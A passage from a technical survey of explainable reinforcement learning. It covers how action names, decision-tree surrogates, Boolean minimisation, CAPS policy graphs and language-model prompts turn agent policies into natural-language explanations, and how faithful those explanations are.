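The 16 entries come to represent 16 ways of moving the arm, each of which adapts to the state. A tree picks one every ten steps. It starts as a "soft" tree with gradual splits, which reinforcement learning can train directly. Wen and colleagues then fit an ordinary CART tree to its choices. The final tree has 64 leaves and completed an average of 3.25 out of four kitchen tasks, compared with 2.11 for a 987-leaf CART tree fitted to the arm commands of a neural-network policy.

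Before fitting the final tree, Wen and colleagues threw out all episodes with fewer than two completed tasks. This improved the tree's performance, but the training labels now come only from the more successful episodes. The tree therefore describes episodes in which the arm mostly didn't get stuck, so it is less useful to an engineer who wants to know why the arm sometimes gets stuck.

The leaves of this tree have labels like "skill 5". Nothing in the training refers to kettles or microwaves by name, so the skills get numbers and a person has to supply the words. Wen and colleagues don't name the skills, but one of their experiments suggests how someone could. They forced the system to use one skill throughout and measured how often it completed each of seven tasks, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. The tasks it completed most often varied with the skill.

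If skill 5 opens the microwave in 90% of such runs and completes no other task, "open the microwave" would be a reasonable name. If skill 9 moves the kettle in 40% of runs and turns on a burner in 35%, neither task would be a suitable name, and keeping the number might be more honest.

This test may miss what some skills do, because in normal use the tree chooses again every ten steps and may select a skill only in certain situations. A skill that is useful only once the microwave is open could score zero on everything when used from the start. Each ten-step choice also covers only a small part of a task. In one episode that Wen and colleagues plotted, the system made about 25 choices to complete four tasks. The name "opens the microwave" would therefore overstate what a single choice does, and "reaches for the microwave handle" might be closer.

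A stricter test would start from states in which the tree selected skill 5, run the skill for its ten steps, and show the result to people who don't know the proposed name to see whether they describe the same movement. Running a different skill from the same states would show whether the movement depends on the choice of skill, since the arm might drift towards the microwave whichever skill is active.

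Wen and colleagues freeze the decoder after the skills have been learned, but they keep adjusting the codebook while the tree learns its task. Entry 5 may therefore produce somewhat different movements at the end of this stage than at the beginning, so a name tested right after the skills were learned would need testing again.

### Predicting a name from a learned action

A program could also do the naming. *CARE* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot model on videos with text descriptions but no recorded commands. The model takes an image and an instruction and computes a *latent action*, a list of numbers meant to capture the next movement. During training, the model uses the latent action to help predict the next image and where 256 points in the picture will move.

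Shi and colleagues tested whether latent actions carry meaning by training a classifier to predict a "semantic label" from different inputs. They used LIBERO Goal, a set of ten simulated robot tasks.

| Input to the classifier | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| First image only | 31.0% |
| First image and nine later images | 80.4% |
| First image and nine latent actions from LAPA | 64.1% |
| First image and nine latent actions from CoMo | 71.2% |
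| First image and nine latent actions from CARE | 84.2% |

LAPA and CoMo are earlier methods for learning actions from video. LAPA uses a codebook, as SkillTree does, while CoMo and CARE use continuous latent actions, which can be any list of numbers. Shi and colleagues argue that a codebook of fixed size can miss fine differences between movements. If so, there is a trade-off, because continuous latent actions lack the codebook's short list of things for people to name.

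The 84.2% shows that the latent actions contain information about the label, but it is less clear whether this information concerns movement. CARE computes its latent actions from the image and the written instruction together, so if the labels correspond to the tasks, the classifier might partly be recovering the instruction. That could also explain why nine latent actions beat nine real images, which come without an instruction. Shi and colleagues don't define the labels, so we can't tell from this result whether the classifier relies on movement or the instruction. Running it on latent actions computed with a wrong or blank instruction would help distinguish the two.

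In their other test, which is more relevant to explanation, they trained a small network to predict the robot's real commands from the latent actions. CARE's latent actions predicted the commands most accurately on the same tasks, with an average squared error of 0.647, against 0.839 for CoMo and 1.241 for LAPA. On another set of tasks, CoMo did slightly better than CARE (0.662 against 0.690).

Even a perfect classifier would only choose from labels that people had already written. It would also name a sequence of nine latent actions, whereas each leaf in a tree needs a name for a single action. At 84.2% accuracy, about one name in six would be wrong, and readers couldn't tell which from the finished sentence.

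### Commands, effects and purposes

Action 1 in Lunar Lander is officially named "fire left engine", a correct label that can mislead because it identifies the command without describing its effect. Some readers will think the craft moves left, and others that an engine on the left pushes it to the right. One can find the effect by placing the craft upright and at rest in the simulator, applying action 1 for a few steps, and reading off the changes in sideways speed and rate of turn.

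The effect of an action often depends on the state, so a name that fits in one state may be wrong in another. The main engine slows the fall when the craft is upright, pushes it sideways when it lies on its side, and speeds up the fall when it is upside down. In Mountain Car, a car at rest at position 0 rolls left even while it pushes right, because gravity is stronger than the engine there, so "pushes right" is accurate but "moves right" is not. In Ms. Pac-Man, "up" describes the joystick, and the character goes up only if no wall is in the way.

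A fixed list of names should therefore describe only commands. If the reader needs to know an action's effect, the program that generates the explanation has to compute it for each state, for example by running the simulator one step ahead. It could then write, "The car pushes right but keeps rolling left."

A word like "flee" also gives the action a purpose. No action number in Ms. Pac-Man could always have this name, because the same joystick movement leads away from a ghost in one state and towards it in another. A programmer could define "flee" as any move that increases the distance to the nearest ghost, which can be checked, but readers would still assume that the agent is trying to avoid the ghost. Under this definition, an agent that heads for a pellet and happens to leave a ghost behind would count as fleeing. To support the ordinary meaning, one would have to remove the ghost and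 see whether the agent still makes the same move.

### Merging names raises the score

Swapping names leaves measured fidelity unchanged, but giving two actions the same name can raise it. Suppose a tree and a policy for a maze game disagree in 8% of states, and in most of those one of them chooses "left" and the other "up-left". An author who finds the distinction fussy calls both actions "left":

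| Share of states | Choices of tree and policy | Same number? | Same name after merging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | identical | yes | yes |
| 5% | one "left", one "up-left" | no | yes |
| 3% | other differences | no | no |

Fidelity is 92% when measured on action numbers and 97% when measured on names, although the tree and the policy are the same. Giving several numbers the same name can never lower fidelity, because actions that match by number also match by name. If every action were called "move", fidelity would be 100%.

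The 97% is correctly the share of states in which "left", understood as "left or up-left", describes both the tree's action and the policy's. But a reader will probably take "left" literally, and in a maze the two moves may lead into different corridors. Merging actions that have opposite effects is worse. Calling both side engines in Lunar Lander "steer" would hide every case in which the tree fires one and the policy fires the other, and an engineer would want to see exactly those cases.

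Actions with different numbers can sometimes have the same effect. RoadRunner's 18 actions cover movement, jumping, ducking and firing, and some of them may do the same thing in a given situation. If so, the fidelity of 54.7% understates how well the tree matches the policy's behaviour. A simulator can also test this by applying two actions from the same state and comparing what happens next. If the results are identical in every state tested, giving both actions the same name hides no difference in behaviour. If the results differ, the author can still merge the names for readability, but should report the fidelity on numbers alongside the fidelity on names and list which actions share a name.

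## How can a tree be turned into sentences by fixed rules?

Once the actions have names, a short program can write the sentences. It needs a phrase for every test in the tree and a *template*, which is a sentence with gaps to fill:

```
The car {action} because {test phrase} and {test phrase}.
```

In the Mountain Car tree, "velocity at most 0" can become "it is not moving right", which also covers a car at rest. "Position at most -0.9" can become "it is at the far left". The program looks up the phrase for each test on a state's decision path and fills the gaps. The three leaves give these sentences:

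- The car pushes left because it is not moving right and is not at the far left.
- The car pushes right because it is not moving right and is at the far left.
- The car pushes right because it is moving right.

Deeper trees often test the same feature several times on one path. If a path checks that the position is above -0.9, then above -0.5, then at most 0.2, the program should merge the three tests into "between -0.5 and 0.2" before translating the range into words.

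The template puts the word "because" in every sentence, whatever the tree looks like. The tree only supports "when", since it returns this action whenever the tests hold. "Because" also suggests that each condition matters, but one of the conditions in the second sentence doesn't.

### Joining leaves that share an action

Two leaves push right. A program can describe both at once by joining their paths with "or":

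```
push right if (velocity > 0) or (velocity ≤ 0 and position ≤ −0.9)
```

This formula has a shorter equivalent:

```
push right if (velocity > 0) or (position ≤ −0.9)
```

If a car at the far left is moving right, the first half of the long formula applies. Otherwise, the second half does. The car gets a push to the right in both cases, so the explanation doesn't need to mention which way it is moving.

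Finding such shorter formulas is called *Boolean minimisation*, and the standard exact method is the Quine-McCluskey algorithm. It writes each combination of conditions as a string of digits. Here the first digit is 1 if the car is moving right, and the second is 1 if it is at the far left. The tree pushes right for 01, 10 and 11. The algorithm merges strings that differ in a single digit and replaces that digit with a dash, so 01 and 11 become -1 ("at the far left, whatever the direction"), and 10 and 11 become 1- ("moving right, wherever it is"). When no more merging is possible, it picks the smallest set of merged strings that covers all the original ones, which in this case includes both -1 and 1-. The only string for a left push is 00, so there is nothing to merge it with.

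Two sentences then describe the whole tree as accurately as the three longer ones did: "The car pushes right when it is moving right or is at the far left. Otherwise it pushes left."

### Tests that make no difference

A car at position -0.95 is pushed right whichever way it is moving, but the template's sentence for a car rolling left there mentions its direction. A reader could reasonably conclude that a car moving right at the same position would get a different action.

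Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, studied how common such tests are. They compared each path with a *sufficient reason*, a set of features whose present values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient reason is *minimal* if dropping any feature from it would break the guarantee. For a car at -0.95 with velocity -0.02, the position alone is a minimal sufficient reason. The velocity alone is not sufficient, because the tree pushes a car with the same velocity to the left at -0.7.

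One of their methods for finding a minimal sufficient reason tests the features on a path one at a time. It lets the feature take any value and checks whether a leaf with a different action can now be reached. If so, the feature stays in the explanation; otherwise it is removed. On the path to the edge leaf, freeing the velocity makes only the right-swing leaf reachable, which also pushes right, so the velocity is removed. Freeing the position makes the left-swing leaf reachable, which has a different action, so the position stays. For trees of up to six levels, removing the unnecessary features from a whole tree took only 0.06 seconds on average.

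Building a better tree wouldn't remove the unnecessary tests. Suppose the right output is "yes" whenever at least one of m features is true. If the first feature a tree tests is true, the output is "yes". Otherwise, the same problem remains with one fewer feature. The longest path to a "yes" therefore tests m − 1 false features before a true one, which would have been enough by itself. Izza and colleagues prove that every fully accurate tree for this function has such a path. The Mountain Car rule is the case with two features. Testing the position first would remove the unnecessary velocity test but add an unnecessary position test to the leaf for cars moving right.

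*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) describes the same pattern in a textbook tree with two thresholds and three leaves, where one path includes an unnecessary test. Izza and colleagues also fitted trees to 67 public datasets with two programs. On average, 32.1% of the paths in one program's trees and 46.9% in the other's had at least one unnecessary feature. In a published tic-tac-toe tree from an algorithm designed to keep trees small, one path tests five squares where two are enough. These trees classify records and don't control anything, so the percentages may differ for policies, but the proof holds for any tree.

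A state can also have several minimal sufficient reasons. For a car at -0.95 that is moving right, either the position or the velocity is enough to determine the action. The example tree tests only the velocity on the way to that leaf, so an explanation restricted to the path would mention the velocity. If the tree tested the position first, it would return the same action as the example tree in every state, but the explanation would mention the position. Which feature the explanation mentions therefore depends on how the tree is arranged and is no evidence about which feature the network uses.

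### What a shorter sentence covers

One reason to keep the whole path is that the leaf's fidelity then applies to the sentence. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, use complete paths as explanations and note that each leaf of a surrogate has its own fidelity, the estimated probability that the original model gives the leaf's output there. A full path covers exactly the states in its leaf, while a shortened sentence also covers states in other leaves.

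Suppose the edge leaf holds 40 logged states and the network pushed right in 38 of them (95%). The shortened sentence "The car pushes right when it is at the far left" also covers states where the car is there but already moving right, which belong to the right-swing leaf. If the log contains 60 of those and the network pushed right in only 45, the sentence matches the network in 83 of the 100 states it covers. The right-swing leaf's own fidelity might not reveal the problem, because it also includes thousands of states from the rest of the track. A program that shortens a path should therefore recount the agreement over all the states the new sentence covers.

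Shortening is therefore harmless for a reader who wants to know about the tree. But if the reader wants to know about the network, removing a distracting condition also makes the claim broader, and the broader claim needs to be checked separately.

### From thresholds to phrases

Replacing -0.9 with "far left" keeps the direction of the test but drops the number, so a reader can't tell whether a car at -0.85 counts as far left. The tree treats that car differently from one at -0.95 if both are rolling left. If an engineer refits the tree and the threshold moves to -0.7, the program may print the same sentence, even though left-moving cars between -0.9 and -0.7 now get the opposite push.

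The engineer could instead fix the meaning of the phrase, for example by defining "far left" as any position up to -0.8. The phrase would then mean the same thing in every explanation, but it would no longer match the tree's test. The sentence "The car pushes right when it is at the far left" would misdescribe what the tree does when the car is rolling left at -0.85. Printing the threshold next to the phrase, as in "at the far left (position at most -0.9)", avoids both problems, though it makes the sentence slightly clumsier.

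### Answering questions about a robot

Hayes and Shah use predicates written in advance and don't fit a tree. Their system records a controller while it runs and builds a model of which states occur and what the controller does in them. An operator first has to specify which program variables and functions are important, as Topin and Veloso (2019) point out in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. The predicates then turn each recorded state into a string of digits, as in the example above.

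Users ask questions by filling in templates. If the recorded controller were the three-leaf tree, the system could answer like this:

| Question | What the system examines | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| When do you push right? | all recorded states with that action | when moving right or at the far left |
| What do you do when you are at the far left? | recorded actions in the states that fit | push right |
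| Why didn't you push right? (asked at -0.7, rolling left) | differences from nearby states with that action | not moving right and not at the far left |

To answer a question about when the controller takes an action, the recorded states in which it took that action are treated as targets and the other recorded states as non-targets. The Quine-McCluskey algorithm searches for the shortest formula that is true of every target and false of every non-target, and a template turns that formula into a sentence.

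Such a formula exists only if the predicates distinguish states where the tree chooses different actions. Suppose "far left" means any position up to -0.8, and the log contains a car rolling left at -0.85 and another at -0.95. The two states get the same string, but the tree's action is to push left in one and right in the other. No formula over these predicates can separate them, so the engineer has to add a predicate or accept an exception.

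The computation needed for minimisation grows quickly with the number of predicates. Each predicate can appear in a merged string as 1, 0 or a dash, so n predicates allow 3ⁿ strings. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) state that the worst-case computation is proportional to 3ⁿ divided by the natural logarithm of n. By that formula, going from 10 predicates to 20 multiplies the computation by about 45,000.

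Hayes and Shah demonstrated their system on hand-written conditional logic, on policies that reinforcement learning had stored in a table, and on deep reinforcement learning. The method works on all three because it needs only recorded states and actions. It also fits no tree that could disagree with the policy. But its answers still generalise from recorded states to unrecorded ones, because the word "when" does not limit them to situations the system has observed.

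### CAPS: counting instead of minimising

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, dropped the exact minimisation. Their system, CAPS, describes groups of similar states and allows exceptions:

1. A user writes predicates and sorts them into groups whose members can't be true together. For Mountain Car there are five for position, such as "on the left slope" and "high up on the left slope", and five for velocity.
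2. CAPS records at most 500 time steps of the policy, including each state, the action and the policy's estimate of future reward.
3. An algorithm called CLTree scatters artificial points evenly among the recorded ones and fits a decision tree that tells the two kinds apart. Regions where the recorded points are dense become clusters.
4. CAPS chooses how far down to cut the tree. It weighs errors in the estimated rewards and the mixture of actions within clusters against the number of clusters.
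5. It draws a graph with the clusters as nodes and the actions as arrows, and gives each cluster a label made from the predicates.

The decision tree in step 3 separates the regions where the car goes from those where it doesn't. It does not copy the policy, and a single cluster can contain several actions. The arrows come from an earlier method by Topin and Veloso, which Liu and colleagues extended with action probabilities. Terra and colleagues' summariser also clusters states before describing them.

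Mountain Car's ten predicates allow 1,024 strings of digits, but only 25 can occur, because a car has one position and one velocity at a time. CAPS describes each cluster without searching through the strings. It calculates the share of the cluster's states in which each phrase is true and keeps the phrases whose share is above a threshold. It then joins phrases from the same group with "or". It joins phrases from different groups with "and" if they are strongly correlated within the cluster, and with "or" if the correlation is weak.

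One cluster in the published Mountain Car graph is labeled "high up on the left slope and moving left slowly". The policy gave no push in 100% of the recorded states there. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of states, and 500 steps of Mountain Car amount to only about five good episodes. If the cluster held 20 independent states, a policy that pushes in 14% of such states would still have about a 5% chance of not pushing in any of them. States from the same episode aren't independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

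The correlation rule can also choose the wrong connecting word. In a cluster of 100 states, two phrases might each be true in 90, with at least one true in every state. Both are then true in 80 states, so "and" would be a good description, but the correlation is about -0.11 and CAPS would write "or". If both phrases are instead true in the same 40 states and false in the other 60, the correlation is 1. With a threshold of 0.3, CAPS would write "and", although the combined description fits only 40% of the cluster.

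Liu and colleagues point out that labels don't affect the graph's fidelity, because CAPS forms the clusters before it applies the predicates. Users can therefore choose their own vocabulary without making the graph less accurate. But they also can't detect a wrong predicate by measuring fidelity, just as they can't detect a swapped action name that way. For instance, Liu and colleagues' description of Mountain Car places the bottom of the valley at position 0, which is partway up the right slope. They may well have programmed the predicates correctly, but a predicate written from that description would label climbing cars as "at the bottom" without changing the measured fidelity.

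### The same clusters described twice

Liu and colleagues compared CAPS with Hayes and Shah's method on CartPole, the standard pole-balancing task. They give three example clusters, shortened here:

| CAPS | Hayes and Shah's method |
|---|---|
| pole upright; cart moving left or right; cart on the left or in the middle | no explanation |
| pole upright or stabilising to the right; cart moving right; cart in the middle | pole not falling left; cart moving right; cart in the middle |
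| pole upright or stabilising to the left; cart moving left; cart in the middle | cart moving left |

Liu and colleagues say that the older method includes a phrase only if it is true of every state in the cluster. They found that the method often had no phrases left, especially with more data, and they suspect that a single contrary state is enough to remove a phrase. This is plausible, because if a phrase is true of each state with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, it has about a 61% chance of being true of all the states in a cluster of 50, and about a 13% chance in a cluster of 200. More data can therefore shorten the explanation, even when the policy behaves quite regularly.

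CAPS gives a description in all three cases, but its phrases have exceptions, possibly many. The first label includes both "moving left" and "moving right". A cart can't do both at once, so the shares of states matching each phrase add up to at most 100%, and both can pass the threshold only if the threshold is below one half. With a threshold that low, a phrase can enter a label without being true of most of the cluster. If the cart is in the middle in 45% of states and the other positions each fall short of the threshold, the label will simply place the cart in the middle.

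The CAPS labels also overlap. A state with an upright pole and a cart moving right in the middle fits both the first and second labels. If the clusters they describe belong to the same graph and the policy acts differently in them, a reader can't tell from the words which action to expect. Imperfect labels can still be useful, though. In Liu and colleagues' user study, non-experts predicted actions better with CAPS than with unlabelled graphs.

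With a fixed list of predicates, raising the threshold makes the remaining phrases more reliable but leaves more of the cluster undescribed. A program could show this trade-off by printing the share of states in which each phrase holds: "The pole is upright (96% of states) and the cart is moving left (58%) or right (42%)." Better predicates could improve both reliability and coverage, since a phrase that fits the policy's real boundaries needs fewer exceptions. Fitting a tree to the policy is one way to look for those boundaries.

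### "Must" and "may" for teams of agents

Boggess and colleagues returned to exact minimisation in 2026 for teams in which each agent has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. In one of their examples, a user asks when robots 2 and 4 do task C. The system simulates several episodes and works out the order of the tasks, but because the robots share no clock, the order of some tasks remains unknown. If task B could have come before or after task C, the system marks "task B completed" as uncertain.

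The Quine-McCluskey algorithm then searches for a minimal formula that separates the points at which robots 2 and 4 complete task C from all other points. The template uses "must" for conditions with a known order and "may" for uncertain ones. In the example, task A must be completed and task B may need to be. The answer also includes the circular condition that robots 2 and 4 must complete task C, because that condition was in the formula.

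"Must" is a strong word here, because it means only that task A came first in every observed simulated episode in which these robots completed task C. Another episode could still contain an exception. To find out whether the robots need task A, one would have to prevent it and see whether they can still complete task C.

For comparison, Boggess and colleagues applied Hayes and Shah's approach to each agent separately and merged the results. In a search-and-rescue task with nine agents, this gave 54 conditions, all worded as certain, while their own method gave nine certain and two uncertain ones. Both methods took less than a second, the new one partly because it considers only features relevant to the question. In a study, 21 participants answered more questions correctly with the new explanations.

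The method did less well in a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, where the robots worked so independently that the order of most events was unknown. The explanation contained no certain conditions and 153 uncertain ones. Each "may" was justified, but a warehouse operator would learn almost nothing from the list about what has to happen first.

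## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

A template prints every test on a decision path, which works for a tree with three leaves. But one path that Zhang and colleagues print from their search-and-rescue simulation has 32 tests, most of them like "engineer is not in room (3, 2)", and few people would finish a paragraph that listed them all. A large language model, a program trained to predict how human writing continues, can pick out the few tests worth mentioning and phrase them naturally, but it can also add claims that none of the tests support.

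### From path to prompt

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, proposed having a language model write the explanation from a decision path. Their revised version from 2025 works like this:

1. Fit a tree to the policy with DAgger. (The 2023 version used logged episodes only.)
2. Send the state through the tree and record its path. If the tree's action differs from the policy's, stop without giving an explanation.
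3. Turn each test on the path into a short phrase by a fixed rule.
4. Put the phrases and the action into a prompt and ask the language model why the agent acted as it did.

The check in step 2 prevents explanations of actions the policy didn't take, but it leaves some actions unexplained. In BabyAI, where an agent has to walk to a red ball, the tree matched the policy's action only about 75% of the time, so about a quarter of the actions would get no explanation. These may include the odd actions that someone looking for a fault most wants to understand.

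The prompt has four parts. The last column shows what they might contain for Mountain Car:

| Part | Search and rescue | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | 20 rooms, what the medic and the engineer can do, which way is north | the valley, the flag, the three pushes |
| How to read the path | the listed features bear directly on the agent's choice, which may not be optimal | the same |
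| Examples | three cases with explanations by a human expert | a few states with explanations |
| The case to explain | the path and the action | "not moving right; not at the far left; pushes left" |

Only the last part of the prompt changes from one explanation to the next. The task description also has to prevent errors the language model would otherwise make. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 swapped north and south on this grid and described rubble as an obstacle, so the prompt defines the directions and states that rubble doesn't block movement.

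A surrogate cannot fully support the second part. The listed features determine the tree's choice, but it is only a guess that they also determine the policy's. If the tree tests the car's position but the network responds to its low speed, the prompt will give the wrong reason, and the language model will have no information to correct it.

The 2023 prompt also suggested that important information missing from the path may not matter to the agent. This is risky because a tree's structure affects which features its paths mention. In one published dialogue, a user asks why the medic did not consider a victim in a certain room. GPT-4 replies that either the observation missed the victim or the medic ignored it, perhaps because of a flaw in its decision-making. GPT-4's only evidence for either answer was the path. Running the policy on the same state with the victim removed would have shown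 whether the victim affected the medic's action.

The language model learns from the examples what to leave out and what to add. In a Pacman example, the expert's explanation uses only two of the path's eight tests, food to the south and no ghost there. It adds that this creates "a safe path to increase Pacman's score", though no test on the path concerns the score. A language model that imitates this example well will also add purposes that the path doesn't contain.

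### Where each part of a sentence comes from

For the Mountain Car state at -0.7 with velocity -0.02, a language model might write: "The car isn't moving right yet, so it pushes left to build momentum for the climb to the flag." The sentence reads as a single claim, but its parts have different support:

| Words | Source | How to check them |
|---|---|---|
| "pushes left" | the recorded action | query the network |
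| "isn't moving right yet" | a test on the path | look at the state; to check it as a reason, change the velocity and query the network |
| "to build momentum for the climb to the flag" | general knowledge of the task | the path can't confirm it |

One could ask the language model to cite the number of the tree test that supports each phrase. A program could then flag phrases with no test, such as the one about momentum. This would catch claims the language model added, but it would not detect errors in the tree itself.

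*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) applies this method, with a newer language model, to a robot that talks with groups of people and has to choose whom to address and what kind of remark to make. The researchers fit trees to the robot's neural network and give the paths to GPT-5.4. One version of the network makes the whole choice at once. Another divides it into stages, such as taking the initiative or responding, and each stage gets its own tree. In an online study, 20 people rated the explanations from the staged version as more helpful, though such ratings don't show which explanations are more accurate.

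A staged explanation can also describe a sequence of decisions that didn't happen. The staged network computes a probability for each complete combination of choices and picks the most probable one. Ignoring the choice of addressee, suppose it gives "take the initiative" 55%, split evenly between a question and a statement, and "respond" 45%, including 40% for an answer. The robot answers because 40% is higher than the 27.5% each for a question and a statement, even though taking the initiative was the more probable first stage. It would be false to write that "the robot first decided to respond and then chose to answer", even though that sounds natural.

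### Testing it on agents with known reasons

To score an explanation, one needs to know why the agent acted, and for a trained network that is the open question. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by explaining agents that follow hand-written rules. In the search-and-rescue task, the medic and the engineer follow one of three behaviours:

- **Search:** explore all the rooms before removing rubble or rescuing victims.
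- **Rescue:** remove rubble and rescue victims as soon as they are found.
- **Fixed:** ignore rubble and victims and move in a set pattern.

The rules supply the correct answer for each action, but they also make the test easier, because people designed these behaviours and can name each in a few words. A trained network might mix several strategies or react to something its designers never considered, and there may be no short phrase that describes what it does.

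Each language model received one of three inputs: the decision path, a sample of the agent's states and actions, or no behaviour data beyond the observation and action in question. The path was written in English phrases, while the observations were given as rows of zeros and ones, because writing one observation out in full took about 1,200 tokens (word fragments) instead of 440. Some of the path's advantage could therefore come from its format being easier to process.

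In the larger of two evaluations, GPT-4o ranked explanations by comparing them with the known reasons, using 100 samples for each behaviour or task in search and rescue, Pacman and BabyAI. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling wrote the explanations. Those based on the path usually ranked first. For example, when GPT-4 explained the Rescue behaviour, GPT-4o ranked the path-based explanation most correct in 50% of cases, the one based on state-action pairs in 29%, and the one written without behaviour data in 21%.

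Zhang and colleagues say that explanations written with the path did best in every task and with every model, but their table contains an exception. In Pacman, GPT-4's explanations without behaviour data were ranked most correct in 40% of cases, compared with 32% for those with the path. Perhaps this agent mostly did what anyone would expect of Pacman, so a guess would often be right.

In the smaller evaluation, a human expert scored GPT-4's explanations by hand, for search and rescue only, with 20 samples for each combination of behaviour, situation and input. The expert checked whether the text identified the agent's strategy and its specific goal, such as the room it was heading for. GPT-4 also had to predict the agent's next action from its own explanation. In a *long-term* situation the goal is more than one step away, and in a *short-term* one the agent reaches it with the present action.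 An *ambiguous* situation is one in which Search and Rescue agents would act alike now but differently at the next step. These are some of the scores:

| Behaviour and situation | Item | Path | State-action pairs | No behaviour data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, ambiguous | strategy | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Search, ambiguous | goal | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Search, long-term | strategy | 90% | 40% | 20% |
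| Search, long-term | goal | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Search, short-term | goal | 70% | 95% | 90% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | strategy | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Rescue, long-term | strategy | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Rescue, short-term | next action | 40% | 75% | 65% |
| Fixed | strategy | 80% | 5% | 0% |
| Fixed | next action | 40% | 65% | 35% |

The first row is the best evidence for the method, because the difference between 18 correct answers out of 20 and none is far too large to be chance. The path evidently gave GPT-4 information about the agent's strategy that it could not get from the other inputs.

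The path is much less useful for identifying goals. For long-term Search, GPT-4 usually named the right strategy but named the right goal in only five of 20 cases. A typical explanation might therefore correctly describe the medic as exploring but give the wrong room as its destination. That is good enough for a user who only wants to know the medic's general habits, but not for a colleague who has to stay out of its way.

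For short-term Search goals, the path did worse than both other inputs. Zhang and colleagues omit this from their written summary, where they name only long-term Rescue as an exception. The difference between 14 and 19 correct answers out of 20 could be chance. Another plausible reason is that the full observation shows whether the next room is unexplored, while a path includes that fact only if the tree tested it.

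They do discuss the poor prediction of the next action in short-term Rescue. A path contains the tests for the present action, and once that action has achieved the goal, those tests help little in predicting the next one. They suggest adding the current observation to the prompt. This would probably help, but it would also give the language model more facts to build an unsupported reason from.

All four language models that wrote the explanations are now several generations old. Newer ones would probably make fewer spatial mistakes, but they still couldn't infer a goal that their input doesn't reveal.

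### Why the gaps fill with ordinary behaviour

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to assume Rescue behaviour in ambiguous situations, such as when the engineer is in room (1, 0) and moves east, which fits both Search and Rescue. Only the path was enough to overcome this assumption. A language model writes what its training text makes likely, and stories about rescue teams are mostly about people who go straight to those in need. If the prompt leaves the agent's purpose open, the model is therefore likely to describe a rescue.

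This helps explain the baselines' good scores for Rescue. Without behaviour data, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 70% of ambiguous Rescue cases and in none of the ambiguous Search cases. It gave roughly the same explanation for both agents, and that explanation happened to be true of the Rescue agent. Participants who chatted with the 2023 system also tended to assume that the agents would rescue first.

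The path improved the Search scores because it made a different explanation more likely. When a path has many tests on whether rooms have been explored and none on rubble, it is hard to explain the action as clearing rubble. A short or uninformative path constrains the text much less. Suppose a faulty Mountain Car policy pushes left in every state. Its tree is a single leaf, so the path contains no tests. A language model asked why the car pushes left could easily reply that the car is building momentum, because most descriptions of Mountain Car mention momentum. An engineer would then read an explanation that describes a working controller, even though this car never reaches the flag.

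Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, counted hallucinations in GPT-4's explanations of the same three behaviours. The rate was at most 15% with the path and between 12% and 60% without behaviour data. For the Fixed behaviour, state-action pairs increased the rate: 57% of explanations contained a hallucination, compared with 30% without behaviour data and 5% with the path. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote more cautiously when it had less information. A few raw examples seem to have prompted it to explain the behaviour confidently without telling it enough to be accurate.

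Hallucination rates were not significantly correlated with correct predictions of the next action, so an explanation can lead to the right prediction and still contain an invented fact.

### Lunar Lander without its name

Lunar Lander appears in many tutorials, so a language model might explain a crash from what it learned about the game in training rather than from the data in the prompt. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, tested this by disguising the task. For each crash, they gave the model the state, action and reward at each of the last 50 steps of the episode, rather than a tree.

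The researchers collected 44 failures in Lunar Lander and 47 in Frozen Lake, where an agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama 3.2 each explained every failure twice, once from a short prompt and once from a long one that included the task's documentation, for a total of 546 explanations. The researchers removed the task's name and reversed the state representation for another 132 explanations of the Lunar Lander failures.

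When the game was disguised, GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 wrote less correct explanations, but their scores for qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness held steady or rose, so a reader could not have noticed the drop in correctness from the style. DeepSeek-R1's explanations improved on every measure, including correctness. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 drew on memorised knowledge of the game and that DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the episode.

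The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The differences were modest, and the researchers acknowledge that a language model might still have recognised the disguised game from the numbers, because the physics stayed the same. The game's name also shows that the craft is supposed to land gently, so even a model that reads the data carefully can be expected to give somewhat less correct explanations without it.

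The scores are also uncertain because GPT-5 graded all the explanations, including its own, and might have scored its own too highly. One of the researchers read all the graded explanations and found the grades mostly reliable, but there was no second human rater. Such a bias would affect comparisons between models more than the drop in GPT-5's own scores, since GPT-5 graded itself in both conditions.

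Zhang and colleagues' Search behaviour is in some ways a better test of whether an explanation relies on prior knowledge. It leaves the task recognisable but changes what the agent does, so an explanation based on what agents usually do in that task is wrong. One could do the same in Lunar Lander by training a policy to hover and checking whether the explanations still describe an attempt to land.

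Short prompts scored better than long ones overall, mainly because the answers were more concise and followed the instructions more closely. Correctness changed little on average, and only Llama 3.2 became more correct with the documentation. A prompt writer should probably include the facts that the model would otherwise get wrong, such as the direction of north, and leave out the rest of the documentation.

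### Facts about the task

Many explanations include a judgement about the environment, such as "this is the safest way to the goal". A decision path can't support such a judgement, so the language model has to work it out. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, tested how well three openly available models do this. They graded answers to questions such as which action is best and which of two states is safer, using a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities from a complete description of a task.

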